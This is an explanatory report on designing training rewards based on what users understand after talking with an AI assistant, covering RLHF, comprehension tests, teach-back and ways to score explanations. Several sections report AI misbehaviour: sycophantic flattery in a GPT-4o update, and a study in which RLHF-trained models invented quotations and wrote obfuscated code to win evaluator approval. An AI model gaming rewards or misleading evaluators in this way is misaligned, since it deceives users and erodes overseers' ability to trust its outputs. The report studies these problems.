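# Rewarding AI assistants for what users understand when no answer key exists

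## Why neither user ratings nor answer keys can score open-ended help

An understanding-based reward is a training score for an AI assistant that depends on what users know, can explain or can do after a conversation, not on how they rate the replies. Most work so far concerns how to measure understanding, and few researchers have trained a model on such a score. The scores developers currently use for training come mainly from people's opinions of replies and from questions with correct answers written in advance.

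People's opinions enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between replies and use them to train a second model, the reward model. Given a request and a reply, it predicts how much people would like the reply and expresses this as a number. Last, the assistant writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use a reward model because asking a person about every trial reply would cost too much.

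When a question has a correct answer, developers can score replies without relying on opinions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts the same problem many times, a program compares each attempt with an answer key (a set of answers fixed as correct before testing began), and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. For computer code, the key is a set of unit tests, which are short checks that run the code on sample inputs. This score, too, measures the reply rather than the user's understanding, so an assistant that solves a student's equation earns full marks even if the student could not solve the next one.

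Any such score stands in for something harder to measure, and training will push a model to exploit the difference. In proxy gaming, the score rises while the thing it stands for does not. Lambert discusses this as over-optimization, with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a prominent example. The usual defence subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version, which limits how far the model can go wrong but doesn't correct the score.

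*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update did well in trials with a small number of users, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The update included several other changes, so the problem can't be attributed to the clicks alone. OpenAI says the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

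### Three questions without an answer key

A patient with a painful knee asks an assistant whether to have surgery or try physiotherapy. Much of the answer can be checked, including the usual recovery time, the recorded complication rates, and what a course of physiotherapy involves. But the right choice depends on how much pain the patient will put up with, how long they can stay off work, and how they feel about an operation that might not help. Two patients with identical scans can reasonably choose differently, so a key that marked either option as correct would be wrong for one of them. The outcome cannot serve as a key either, because a well-informed choice can still turn out badly.

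When a researcher asks what a body of studies shows, the assistant can be right or wrong about whether a cited paper exists, how many people took part, what the investigators measured and what effect they found. The overall conclusion is harder to score because competent reviewers disagree about how to weigh a large study with a weak design against a small, careful one, and next year's trial may change the conclusion. Experts could write a rubric listing the points a good answer should contain, but it would reflect their own judgement, and it would still score the reply rather than what the researcher understood.

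The third case is a voter who asks whether rent control is a good idea. A question is contested when informed people disagree about it because their values differ or because the evidence does not settle it, and both are true of rent control. The voter can look up what the proposal on the ballot would cap, which buildings it exempts, and what a given study found in a given city. The cap's effect on the supply of flats in the voter's own city can only be forecast, and how much to weigh the security of current tenants against the prospects of people still looking for a flat is a moral question. An AI developer who wrote an answer key for the voter's question would be training the assistant on the developer's own politics.

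### What immediate ratings pick up

Users who have just read an answer can judge only what is apparent at that point, and much of that has little to do with whether they understood it. This limits what we can learn by asking them whether the answer helped, which is the obvious fallback when no answer key exists.

Length is the clearest example. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 29,347 replies rated by 1,396 people in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. People rated up to four models' replies to the same prompt from 1 to 100. Of twelve text features, length had the strongest link with ratings. With the prompt and model held constant, a reply one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher. People also perceived longer replies as more factual and informative, but that impression had almost no link with the density of numbers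 and names, a rough measure of how much information a text carries.

In these data, longer replies may well have had more substance too. The median reply was only 57 words, and participants asked for longer answers more often than for shorter ones. The study is also observational. Still, a reward model fitted to such ratings would learn to favour length whether or not the extra words taught users anything. *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of student teams with an AI teammate, found a similar pattern, with ratings of the agent's helpfulness rising and falling with how much it wrote in a session.

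Explanations are closer to the subject because their purpose is to make a reader understand. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and they earned a bonus for correctly judging whether an answer was right. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw R1's reasoning trace (the text it generates before its answer), a summary of that trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or an explanation arguing both for and against it.

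After each problem, the researchers asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants rated the one-sided explanation helpful most often, in 83.0% of responses, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model had written the one-sided explanation afterwards, independently of R1's reasoning, so the text did not describe the process participants felt they understood.

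The same participants' verdicts on the answers show what the explanations did for their judgement:

| What participants saw | Called the explanation helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | not asked | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

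The explanations people rated most helpful made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Only the two-sided version raised acceptance of right answers while clearly lowering acceptance of wrong ones. With 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, the gap between 58.0% and 54.2% is only a few judgements, too few to conclude that one-sided explanations do harm. The mismatch between what people called helpful and what helped them tell right from wrong is better supported.

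Assistants also lose approval when they disagree with users on contested questions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. Users of the version instructed to put accuracy above agreement rated their satisfaction 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the version without special instructions. In a separate test, where a simulated user pushed back on factual questions, the accuracy version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, against 59.6% for the uninstructed one. The ratings and accuracy figures come from different tasks, however, and the accuracy version may have lost points for its tone rather than for disagreeing. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality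 even though those replies worsened their judgement.

An assistant that users rate highly can still help them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a measurably sycophantic model improved people's accuracy on average, on questions that had a correct answer. But developers cannot infer the benefit from the rating. In a comparison of two aids for software testing, *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), participants found a general-purpose AI more helpful than a tutor that only gave recommendations, yet it brought no significant advantage in how many requirements their tests covered, and neither group's self-assessed knowledge consistently improved.

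Ratings on questions of values may also not express settled preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often make up an answer on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data flipped the majority verdict on whether a reply was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

### What happens when a model trains on approval

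The studies of ratings above measured what people like but did not train any models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to observe approval and correctness diverge during training. The researchers chose two tasks with answer keys so that they could check the evaluators. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its pick. In APPS, a set of programming problems, it wrote a program.

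The design separates three rewards. The true reward is correctness according to the answer key. The human reward is the verdict of evaluators under a time limit, either 35 freelancers with three minutes per reading question or 10 students with ten minutes per program. The training reward is an automatic substitute for those evaluators. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of arguments on this task and one to general chatbot preferences. For programs, the training reward was whether the code passed the two easiest unit tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests each.

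After the model was trained, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on QuALITY and 14.3 on APPS, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model (from 41.0% to 65.1%) and by 18.3 points on APPS (from 29.6% to 47.9%). Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the increase. The model had become better at inventing supporting quotations and statistics, and at writing tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

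Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training run had cut the QuALITY passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the passage. A model trained under those conditions cannot learn to be right, only to be persuasive. When they restored the passages and switched to a newer model that could hold them, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the gaming disappeared. The newer model also showed no gaming when the passages were still cut, though its accuracy stayed close to guessing. They did not rerun the human evaluation, retrain on the programming task or test the task-specific reward model, and they accept that, in general, optimizing for human feedback creates an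 incentive to mislead.

So the original figures are probably too high for ordinary RLHF. The flaw was milder on APPS, where the training run cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions but the reward still came from running real unit tests. On QuALITY, the reward model scored arguments without the passage, and the model being trained usually lacked the part that held the answer. Wen and colleagues defended the missing passage as realistic because evaluators have limited information too. That defense is weak for a reading test, but raters of the rent-control question are normally in a similar position, because no passage gives the verdict. Neither experiment tested a question of that kind. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to doing so. It found that RLHF pushed the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score above 80%, and that the trained model used more weasel words and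 empty rhetoric on a test of political neutrality.

### What a reward for understanding would have to score

"Understanding" covers at least three things, and a person can have one without another. The first is knowing the content, so that a patient can say what an operation involves and how often it goes wrong. The second is being able to give the reasons and use them, so that if six weeks of physiotherapy bring no improvement, the patient can work out what that changes. The third is using all of this to choose well, which for the patient means choosing the option that fits their own priorities.

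A voter can recite four arguments on each side of rent control and not know which ones apply to their city. A patient can explain the trade-off perfectly and then agree to surgery because the surgeon seemed to expect it. People who trust a good adviser, on the other hand, often choose well with little idea why. An assistant could therefore succeed by steering people if it were rewarded only for their good choices, or by drilling them if it were rewarded only for what they recall.

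Whichever of these a developer wants to reward, the score needs the same five parts.

| Part | What it is | In the patient's case |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person whose understanding counts, or a language model playing that person | The patient |
| Probe | Whatever the user has to answer or do afterwards | "What could go wrong with each option?" |
| Reference | The standard for scoring the response | A hospital leaflet, or the patient's own priorities |
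| Grader | The person or model that compares response and reference | A nurse, or a language model |
| Delay | The time between conversation and probe | Ten minutes, or six weeks |

For a single user, after the delay,

reward = grader(probe response, reference)

and the assistant's reward is the average over users:

R = (1/n) × [G(a₁, r₁) + G(a₂, r₂) + … + G(aₙ, rₙ)]

where G is the grader, aᵢ is what user i answered, and rᵢ is the reference for that user. The reference carries an index because it can differ from person to person. A leaflet is the same for every patient; priorities are not. The average also conceals something. If half the users score 1 and the other half 0, R is 0.5, exactly as it is when everyone scores 0.5, and a developer who cares about the people left behind has to look at the spread.

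An ordinary thumbs-up is a degenerate case of this scheme. The probe is "was this good?", the delay is close to zero, users grade themselves, and there is no reference outside the reply. The RLHS method keeps the rating but lengthens the delay so that users first see simulated consequences of the advice. Verifiable rewards have a reference and a grader but no user. The fix to the QuALITY experiment in effect gave the grader its reference, and accuracy rose once the model could also read the passage.

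R is still a proxy, and a model can raise it without improving users' understanding. An assistant might teach only what the probe tests, or coach users to repeat phrases that the grader scores highly. The reference needs the most care for open-ended help, because whoever writes it decides what counts as understanding. A published source is enough for complication rates, but if a language model writes the reference for the rent-control question, training rewards the assistant for moving voters towards that model's view.

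## Comprehension checks: testing what the user took in

A comprehension check tests whether the user took in specific content, usually by comparing their answers with a text, which is the easiest reference to agree on. For example, after a patient has discussed a hospital leaflet on knee surgery with an assistant, anyone can ask the patient how long recovery usually takes and compare the answer with the leaflet. These checks suit the parts of an open-ended question whose answers are already written down, such as the complication rates of an operation or the exemptions in a rent-control proposal. Most of the evidence is about measuring comprehension, but two research groups have also used the scores to train a model.

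### Testing before and after

Education researchers have long measured learning by giving people the same test twice. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, adapted the method to science news. It has four steps:

1. Someone writes questions from a source, such as a paper's abstract, and keeps only those whose answers the source states or implies.
2. The reader answers them from background knowledge.
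3. The reader reads an article about the paper or, in the case of an assistant, has the conversation.
4. The reader answers the same questions again, without going back to the text.

Knowledge gain is the second score minus the first. With each score written as the share of questions answered correctly, the two usual versions are

raw gain = post − pre

normalized gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

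Normalized gain divides what the reader gained by what the reader still had to learn. Suppose two patients take a ten-question test on knee surgery:

| | Before | After | Raw gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |
| Ben | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |

Both learned three answers, but Ben closed three quarters of his gap and Ana less than half of hers.

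The choice of formula doesn't change which of two replies scores higher for a single user, because the user's first score is fixed before the assistant replies. The choice matters when a developer averages over users, because normalized gain gives Ben's three answers twice the weight of Ana's. An assistant trained on it would therefore get more reward for teaching people who already know most of the material. Normalized gain is also erratic near the top of the scale. A user who starts with nine right answers and drops to eight gets −1, and one who starts with ten gets no score because the formula divides by zero.

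A test beforehand also tells readers what to look for. Developers with enough readers can avoid this by dropping the first test. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google study in which researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by a language model, or both, and tested them only afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups' starting knowledge about equal on average, so a difference in final scores estimates the effect of the simplification. Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals, and the difference reached 14.6 percentage points for biomedical papers. The researchers wrote the questions without seeing the simplified versions, so the wording could not favour the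 model.

Some participants could look back at the text while answering. Those who couldn't scored up to about nine points lower, although simplification helped them by a similar amount. In an earlier pilot with long texts, the researchers found that people who could see the text might simply be searching it for answers. For a patient who will be at home without the leaflet, the relevant score is the one from participants who couldn't look back.

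Every question in the test by Soós and colleagues includes the option "I do not know". They count it as incorrect when computing accuracy but record it separately from wrong answers. A patient who doesn't know whether an operation carries a risk of blood clots may well ask the surgeon, while one who is sure there is none has no reason to. If an assistant moves a patient from not knowing to being wrong, the gain in accuracy is zero even though the patient is worse off.

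Guessing can also inflate the measured gain. Each set of six questions has two true/false items and four with four possible answers, so blind guessing gets two right on average. A reader who chooses "I do not know" throughout the first test and guesses throughout the second will show an average raw gain of about 0.33 without having learned anything. An assistant could therefore raise its reward by making readers more willing to guess. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer on the four-option questions, and a full point on the true/false ones, would bring the average score from blind guessing to zero.

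### What students learned from news, abstracts and tweets

Soós and colleagues tested whether knowledge gain could be used to distinguish good explanations from poor ones. They chose 30 research topics, each with a paper's abstract, a professional news article and a post or thread from X. A language model drafted six questions from each abstract, and the researchers checked them by hand. Four of the six have answers stated explicitly in the abstract, and the other two require some inference. Thirty science and engineering undergraduates read ten topics in each format, with the formats rotated between groups so that every topic appeared in all three.

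| Format | Score after reading (out of 100) | Raw gain (points) | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 80.3 | 58.6 | 168 seconds |
| Abstract | 75.2 | 54.0 | 92 seconds |
| Tweet or thread | 48.6 | 26.7 | 36 seconds |

Scores before reading were between 21 and 22. Students who read news articles or abstracts did clearly better than those who read tweets, but the news and abstract groups did not differ significantly from each other. The tweet group did worse partly because the questions came from the abstracts, and a short post leaves out most of an abstract. The more informative result is that students who read the news article did at least as well as those who read the abstract.

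They also spent nearly twice as long on it. Knowledge gain doesn't account for the time users spend, so an assistant rewarded for it would have a reason to write long answers, much as one trained on immediate ratings does. But to earn a reward for knowledge gain, the extra text would at least have to teach something the test covers.

### Selecting training articles by knowledge gain

The same researchers then used knowledge gain to choose training data. For each abstract, a language model wrote several candidate news articles, and a simulated reader (another language model, prompted to answer as a student might) estimated how much each would teach. The researchers kept the articles with a positive estimated gain and fine-tuned a small model to imitate them. They did no reinforcement learning, so knowledge gain influenced the small model only through the choice of examples and never as a score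 for its own articles.

People recruited online then took the before-and-after test on articles about 20 topics. Some articles came from the fine-tuned model and some from the strongest automated alternative, which used the same underlying model without fine-tuning but revised its first draft.

| | Tuned writer | Rival | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct before | 0.424 | 0.410 | not given |
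| Share correct after | 0.881 | 0.855 | .032 |
| Raw gain | 0.457 | 0.446 | .695 |
| Normalized gain | 0.777 | 0.719 | .048 |

The difference in raw gain is about one extra correct answer per 15 articles, and could easily be chance. Normalized gain shows a clearer advantage, but the tuned writer's readers also started with slightly higher scores, and the formula gives each further correct answer more weight when the starting score is higher. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between readers and topics and left out the 62 of 640 readings that began with a perfect score, gave a p-value of .015. The tuned writer probably taught a little more, but it is harder to say whether the filter was responsible, because the rival had no fine-tuning at all. A writer trained on filtered articles was compared with one trained on all of them only in tests with simulated readers.

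In a separate comparison, people preferred the tuned writer's article 87% of the time, so preferences matched the learning results here. But the judges could see the abstract, and about 62% of the reasons they gave concerned accuracy. A patient who asks an assistant about knee surgery usually has no such text to check the answer against.

Average ratings and comprehension can also rise together even when the people who give higher ratings aren't the ones who understood more. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people without medical training summaries of six medical reviews each. Participants read expert-written summaries of three reviews. For the other three, they asked a chatbot questions and then read a summary that a language model had tailored to those questions. Participants scored higher on comprehension with the tailored summaries (9.83 against 9.03) and rated them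 higher on all nine measures of quality. But across participants, no correlation between ratings and comprehension exceeded 0.08 in either direction, although a sample of 50 can't rule out a modest link.

Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The lack of correlation between ratings and comprehension matters more for training. A developer who averages over many readers might pick the better of two assistants from ratings alone, but a reward computed for each conversation relies on one user's rating, which in this study was almost unrelated to how much that user understood. Averages can also mislead, since Chan and colleagues cite Guo, Sohn and Leroy (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, as finding that people understood human-written summaries better than AI-written ones but rated the two about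 equally.

### Using the test score as a reward

Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot on comprehension scores. The chatbot explains a hospital discharge note, which tells patients what was wrong and what to do at home. It first learned to imitate synthetic conversations between an educator and a patient. It then talked with a language model playing the patient, which answered questions about the note after each conversation. The share of correct answers determined the chatbot's reward.

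The simulated patient's scores rose during training, and the chatbot's replies became shorter. Jang and colleagues suggest that extra information had been causing the simulated patient to give wrong answers. The replies also became slightly easier to read. The imitation stage had already lowered them from a US school grade level of 10.8 to 7.6, and reinforcement learning lowered them to 7.2. The chatbot had also learned a list of recommended conversational strategies by imitation, including building a relationship and responding to emotions. Some of these weakened during reinforcement learning, which did not reward the chatbot for using them.

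Thirteen students then played the patient in a test with real people. The four who talked to the chatbot averaged 72% on the comprehension questions, compared with 65% for the five who talked to another student and 75% for the four who talked to an expert. These groups are far too small to rank the three kinds of teacher. Nobody talked to the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning, so the test can't show what the reward added for human patients.

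### Teach-back: checking during the conversation

Clinicians often check what a patient has understood while there is still time to correct a misunderstanding. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) reviews a method in which a clinician explains something, asks the patient to say it back in their own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again until the patient has it right. Clinicians need a check like this because they tend to overestimate how well they communicate. In one study the review cites, 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could state it. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that teach-back is a way to improve the clinician's communication, not a test of the patient. A reward for an assistant would likewise have to treat a user's poor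 restatement as the assistant's failure.

*The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of teach-back in a Dutch emergency department. Nurses asked patients to restate their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and the symptoms that should bring them back. A researcher then scored each patient's recall of the same four topics. With the standard discharge talk, 49% of patients had a gap in at least one topic. Adding teach-back reduced this to 11.9% and took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds.

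When the researchers telephoned two to four days later, 34.1% of the teach-back patients had a gap, compared with 53.1% of the others. The later figures give the fairer comparison because, just before the earlier questioning, the nurses had rehearsed with patients the same points the researcher then asked about. The study was not randomized, though, and the two groups came to the hospital in different months.

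Reviewers of the wider evidence are mostly favourable but cautious about how much teach-back itself contributes. Talevski and colleagues found benefits in 19 of 20 studies, but rated only four of the 20 as methodologically strong. In a study of diabetes education, teach-back improved immediate recall but not recall two weeks later. In 18 studies of heart patients, Rosa and colleagues found that knowledge and self-care improved more consistently than hospital readmissions did.

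*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) covers only randomized trials, nine in all, with 1,299 participants. The clearest benefit was that parents measured medicine doses more accurately. The reviewers found only low-certainty evidence that parents also knew more, and they rated none of the main results at low risk of bias. Several trials combined teach-back with other help, such as picture-based instructions or a standard dosing syringe, so it is unclear which part worked.

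None of these studies trained an AI system. A developer using teach-back as a reward would have to decide which restatement to score. In a study of inhaler use that Talevski and colleagues include, 86% of 42 patients used the correct technique after one round of teach-back, and all of them did after two. Because teach-back repeats until the patient succeeds, a reward based on the last attempt would give almost every conversation full marks. The first attempt better reflects how clear the original explanation was. Timing also matters, because the share of Dutch teach-back patients with a gap nearly tripled within days of leaving the hospital.

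### What a test written from a source misses

All these checks use the source as the answer key, so the score measures whether readers took in the source's claims, not whether those claims are true. If an abstract overstates its result, an article that repeats the overstatement will score well, and a reader who corrects for it will lose a point.

Comprehension checks can also miss omissions. Mahajan and colleagues tested emergency department patients only on what the doctor had told them, and skipped the question on any topic the doctor had left out. Doctors told only 63% of patients which symptoms should prompt them to return. The rest were not asked about those symptoms, so not knowing them did not count as a gap in comprehension.

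A comprehension test can also miss false additions if no question covers them. In a separate test of five language models, Chan and colleagues compared generic summaries with ones tailored to a reader's profile. For GPT-5.2, the share of added explanations that passed a check against medical literature fell from 64% to 51% when the model received the profile. A comprehension test written from the original review would not detect this drop unless an invented explanation contradicted one of the test's answers.

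Whoever picks the questions decides what the test treats as important. Chan and colleagues had three medical annotators each choose four questions from a list of ten, and measured agreement as the number of questions chosen in common divided by the total number of different questions chosen. On the ten reviews that all three annotated, agreement was 41%, compared with about 27% for two people choosing at random. The annotators were told to favour a study's motivation and results over its methods, which is sensible for a lay summary. But a researcher who asks an assistant what a body of studies shows needs to know each study's size and design, and a test without questions on these would give the assistant no reason to mention them. If a language model picks the questions, its choices will shape what the assistant is rewarded for.

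Soós and colleagues go further, instructing their question-checking model to reject questions about study methods and any that contain words such as "reported", "observed" or "estimated". One of their examples replaces a question about which chemical "showed the strongest reported association" with one about which chemical "has the strongest association" with oral cancers. This is meant to let people answer without having seen the paper, as they must in the first round of the test. But the new wording presents one study's finding as a general fact, and readers get credit for accepting it as one.

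Training on such questions would push a writer the same way. Soós and colleagues warn that optimizing for knowledge gain could favour answers that are easy to find over nuance and scientific caution, and that doing so directly, with reinforcement learning, could make a writer overfit the questions. This pressure is hard to judge from the score alone, as their examples show. One question asked whether volcanic rock between basalt and rhyolite in composition was common at Yellowstone in a certain period. The tuned writer's article stated that there was none, while the rival's never mentioned it. The explicit statement is better for readers, but a writer that learns to state test answers outright may also learn to write that an operation relieves pain when the source says only that it may relieve pain in some patients.

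Question writers could counter this by asking about the uncertainty itself, such as how confident the investigators were or which patients they left out. That works only where the source supplies an answer. Whether a rent cap would have the same effects in a voter's own city as in the city studied depends on assumptions that the study can't settle. Soós and colleagues' rules require replacing any question that depends on assumptions.

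## Whether users can explain the reasoning and use it without the assistant

A quiz on a rent-control study can't show whether a voter can use it to reason about their own city. Explain-backs, in which users state the reasoning in their own words, and transfer tests, in which they apply it to a new case without the assistant, come closer to showing this. Almost all the evidence on both is about using them to measure understanding rather than to train assistants. Researchers have trained a model on a related score, but they did so to make it describe its own behaviour accurately, not to help people understand a topic.

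### Why users' own reports are unreliable

The cheapest way to find out whether people understand something is to ask them. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed how far off the answers can be. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
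2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain something than before. They called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. A later calculation from two of their studies found that ratings fell by about half the typical spread of individual scores (Cohen's d = 0.49). People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Education doesn't eliminate the illusion, since graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field.

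One possible cause, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts make it work. Similarly, a voter might know what a rent cap would do to their own rent and mistake that for knowing what it would do to the housing market. Easy access to answers may add to the confusion. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may believe they "know" whatever they can get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that this illusion will grow as access gets easier.

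In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at charts meant to show how an AI system reaches its decisions. Adding an explanation by a language model raised their sense of understanding by 0.47 standard deviations, and their trust in the AI also rose. An earlier experiment gives developers reason to be wary of that combination. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) studied systems that answer questions about images, and in one condition removed the colour from the images to make the systems do worse. Participants who received explanations rated the systems' impaired abilities higher than those who received none did.

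The most relevant experiments for contested questions asked people to explain policies. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, reported that explaining in detail how a policy works made people feel they understood it less and made their attitudes more moderate. Listing reasons for their preference had neither effect.

The finding that explaining a policy moderates people's opinions has not replicated. FORRT's *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers three close replications, all preregistered and all unsuccessful. It also lists a 2023 study by Walker and colleagues, who found more extreme positions when people put their understanding into words. In the three failed replications, people still felt they understood less after explaining,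 so the illusion of understanding seems to extend to policies. But a developer shouldn't expect explaining to soften anyone's opinion, or treat a softened opinion as a sign of understanding.

The drop in self-ratings can't serve as the score either. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. A voter who has just struggled to explain how a zip works may lower their rating on rent control, but that doesn't show what they know about rent control. The explanation is the informative part of the exercise, and someone has to score it.

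### Scoring an explanation that has no model answer

Political scientists ran into the same difficulty when they wanted to measure the quality of people's opinions without deciding which opinions were right. Cappella, Price and Nir (2002), in *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, count the relevant reasons people can give for their own view and the relevant reasons they can give for the opposing one:

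argument repertoire = reasons for own view + reasons for opposing view

The grader judges whether a reason is relevant and different from the previous one, but not whether it is convincing. Cappella and colleagues found the measure reliable. People who gave more relevant, distinct reasons were also more likely to attend online discussion groups during the 2000 US presidential campaign.

The total can hide a one-sided understanding of the question, because a user who gives six reasons for their own view and none for the other scores the same as one who gives three of each. A developer could avoid this by using the smaller of the two counts as the score. Separating what the assistant taught from what the user already knew is harder. *Argument repertoire*, a short summary of the measure, reports that high scorers are older, more educated, more knowledgeable about politics and more committed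 to their parties. A developer would therefore need to compare counts from before and after the conversation, as knowledge gain does with quiz scores, or randomly assign users to assistants. The summary also objects that someone who simply enjoys debating can score well, because the measure doesn't test whether people can say what would prove them wrong.

In the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011, people who hold a view grade how well someone who disagrees with it can state it. The name comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. For example, a supporter of rent control writes the case against it as an opponent would. Real opponents then read that text alongside statements by other opponents and judge which are genuine. In a milder version, they judge only whether the text states their view fairly.

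Judges who expect impostors will reject some genuine statements, so the raw share of judges who accept a text is misleading. One way to correct for this is

score = share accepting the user's text / share accepting genuine texts

If 60% of judges accept the supporter's text and 75% accept the genuine ones, the score is 0.8. The opponents themselves provide the reference, so neither the developer nor the assistant defines what the other side thinks on a contested question. But opponents of rent control disagree among themselves, and a landlord might reject a statement that an economist would accept. Judges may also respond more to their own side's slogans and tone than to the reasoning. And the test measures how faithfully someone can state a view, not whether its factual claims are true.

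A grader can also assess the structure of an explanation. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, scored students' business recommendations for coherent logic, mechanisms and falsifiability. Coherent logic is a chain in which each step leads to the next. A mechanism is a reason why one step leads to another. Falsifiability means stating conditions under which that link might fail, which the argument repertoire leaves out. A grader can score all three without judging whether the recommendation is right, but a coherent, detailed chain can still be false.

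In a transfer test, the grader changes the case and asks the user what follows. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes near transfer, to an unseen but similar task, from far transfer, to a radically different domain. As a near-transfer test, a voter who has discussed one city's rent cap might get a revised version of the proposal. The grader can mark whether the voter notices which of their reasons the revision affects and whether their conclusion fits those reasons, but can't mark the conclusion itself if the question is contested. Someone still has to decide beforehand which reasons the revision affects, so the test still needs a reference answer.

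### One repeated summary and one explanation

Suppose an assistant tells two voters that a rent cap protects current tenants from sudden increases and keeps neighbourhoods stable, but may reduce the supply of flats and discourage repairs. Both voters favour the cap. Asked to explain the issue, Nadia writes:

"Rent control protects current tenants from sudden rent increases and keeps neighbourhoods stable, but it may also reduce the number of flats to rent and lead landlords to spend less on repairs."

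Tom writes:

"I'm for it because people here have to move when the rent jumps, and then their children change schools. Opponents worry about people who are still looking for a flat. If owners earn more by selling than by renting under the cap, some will sell, and there will be fewer flats to rent. I'd worry less about that if most of the flats belonged to a housing association that isn't allowed to sell."

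For the transfer test, both then learn that the city has changed the proposal to let landlords reset the rent to market level whenever a tenant leaves. The scores below are what a strict grader would plausibly give.

| Method | Nadia's repetition | Tom's explanation | Does the repetition pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument repertoire | 2 + 2 = 4 reasons | 1 + 1 = 2 reasons | Yes, with the higher score |
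| Ideological Turing test | Opponents accept her two points | Opponents accept his point about supply | Yes |
| Logic, mechanism, falsifiability | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | No, but only because the assistant gave no mechanism |
| Transfer test | Lists the same four points again | Expects fewer owners to sell, and sees that landlords now gain when a tenant leaves | No |

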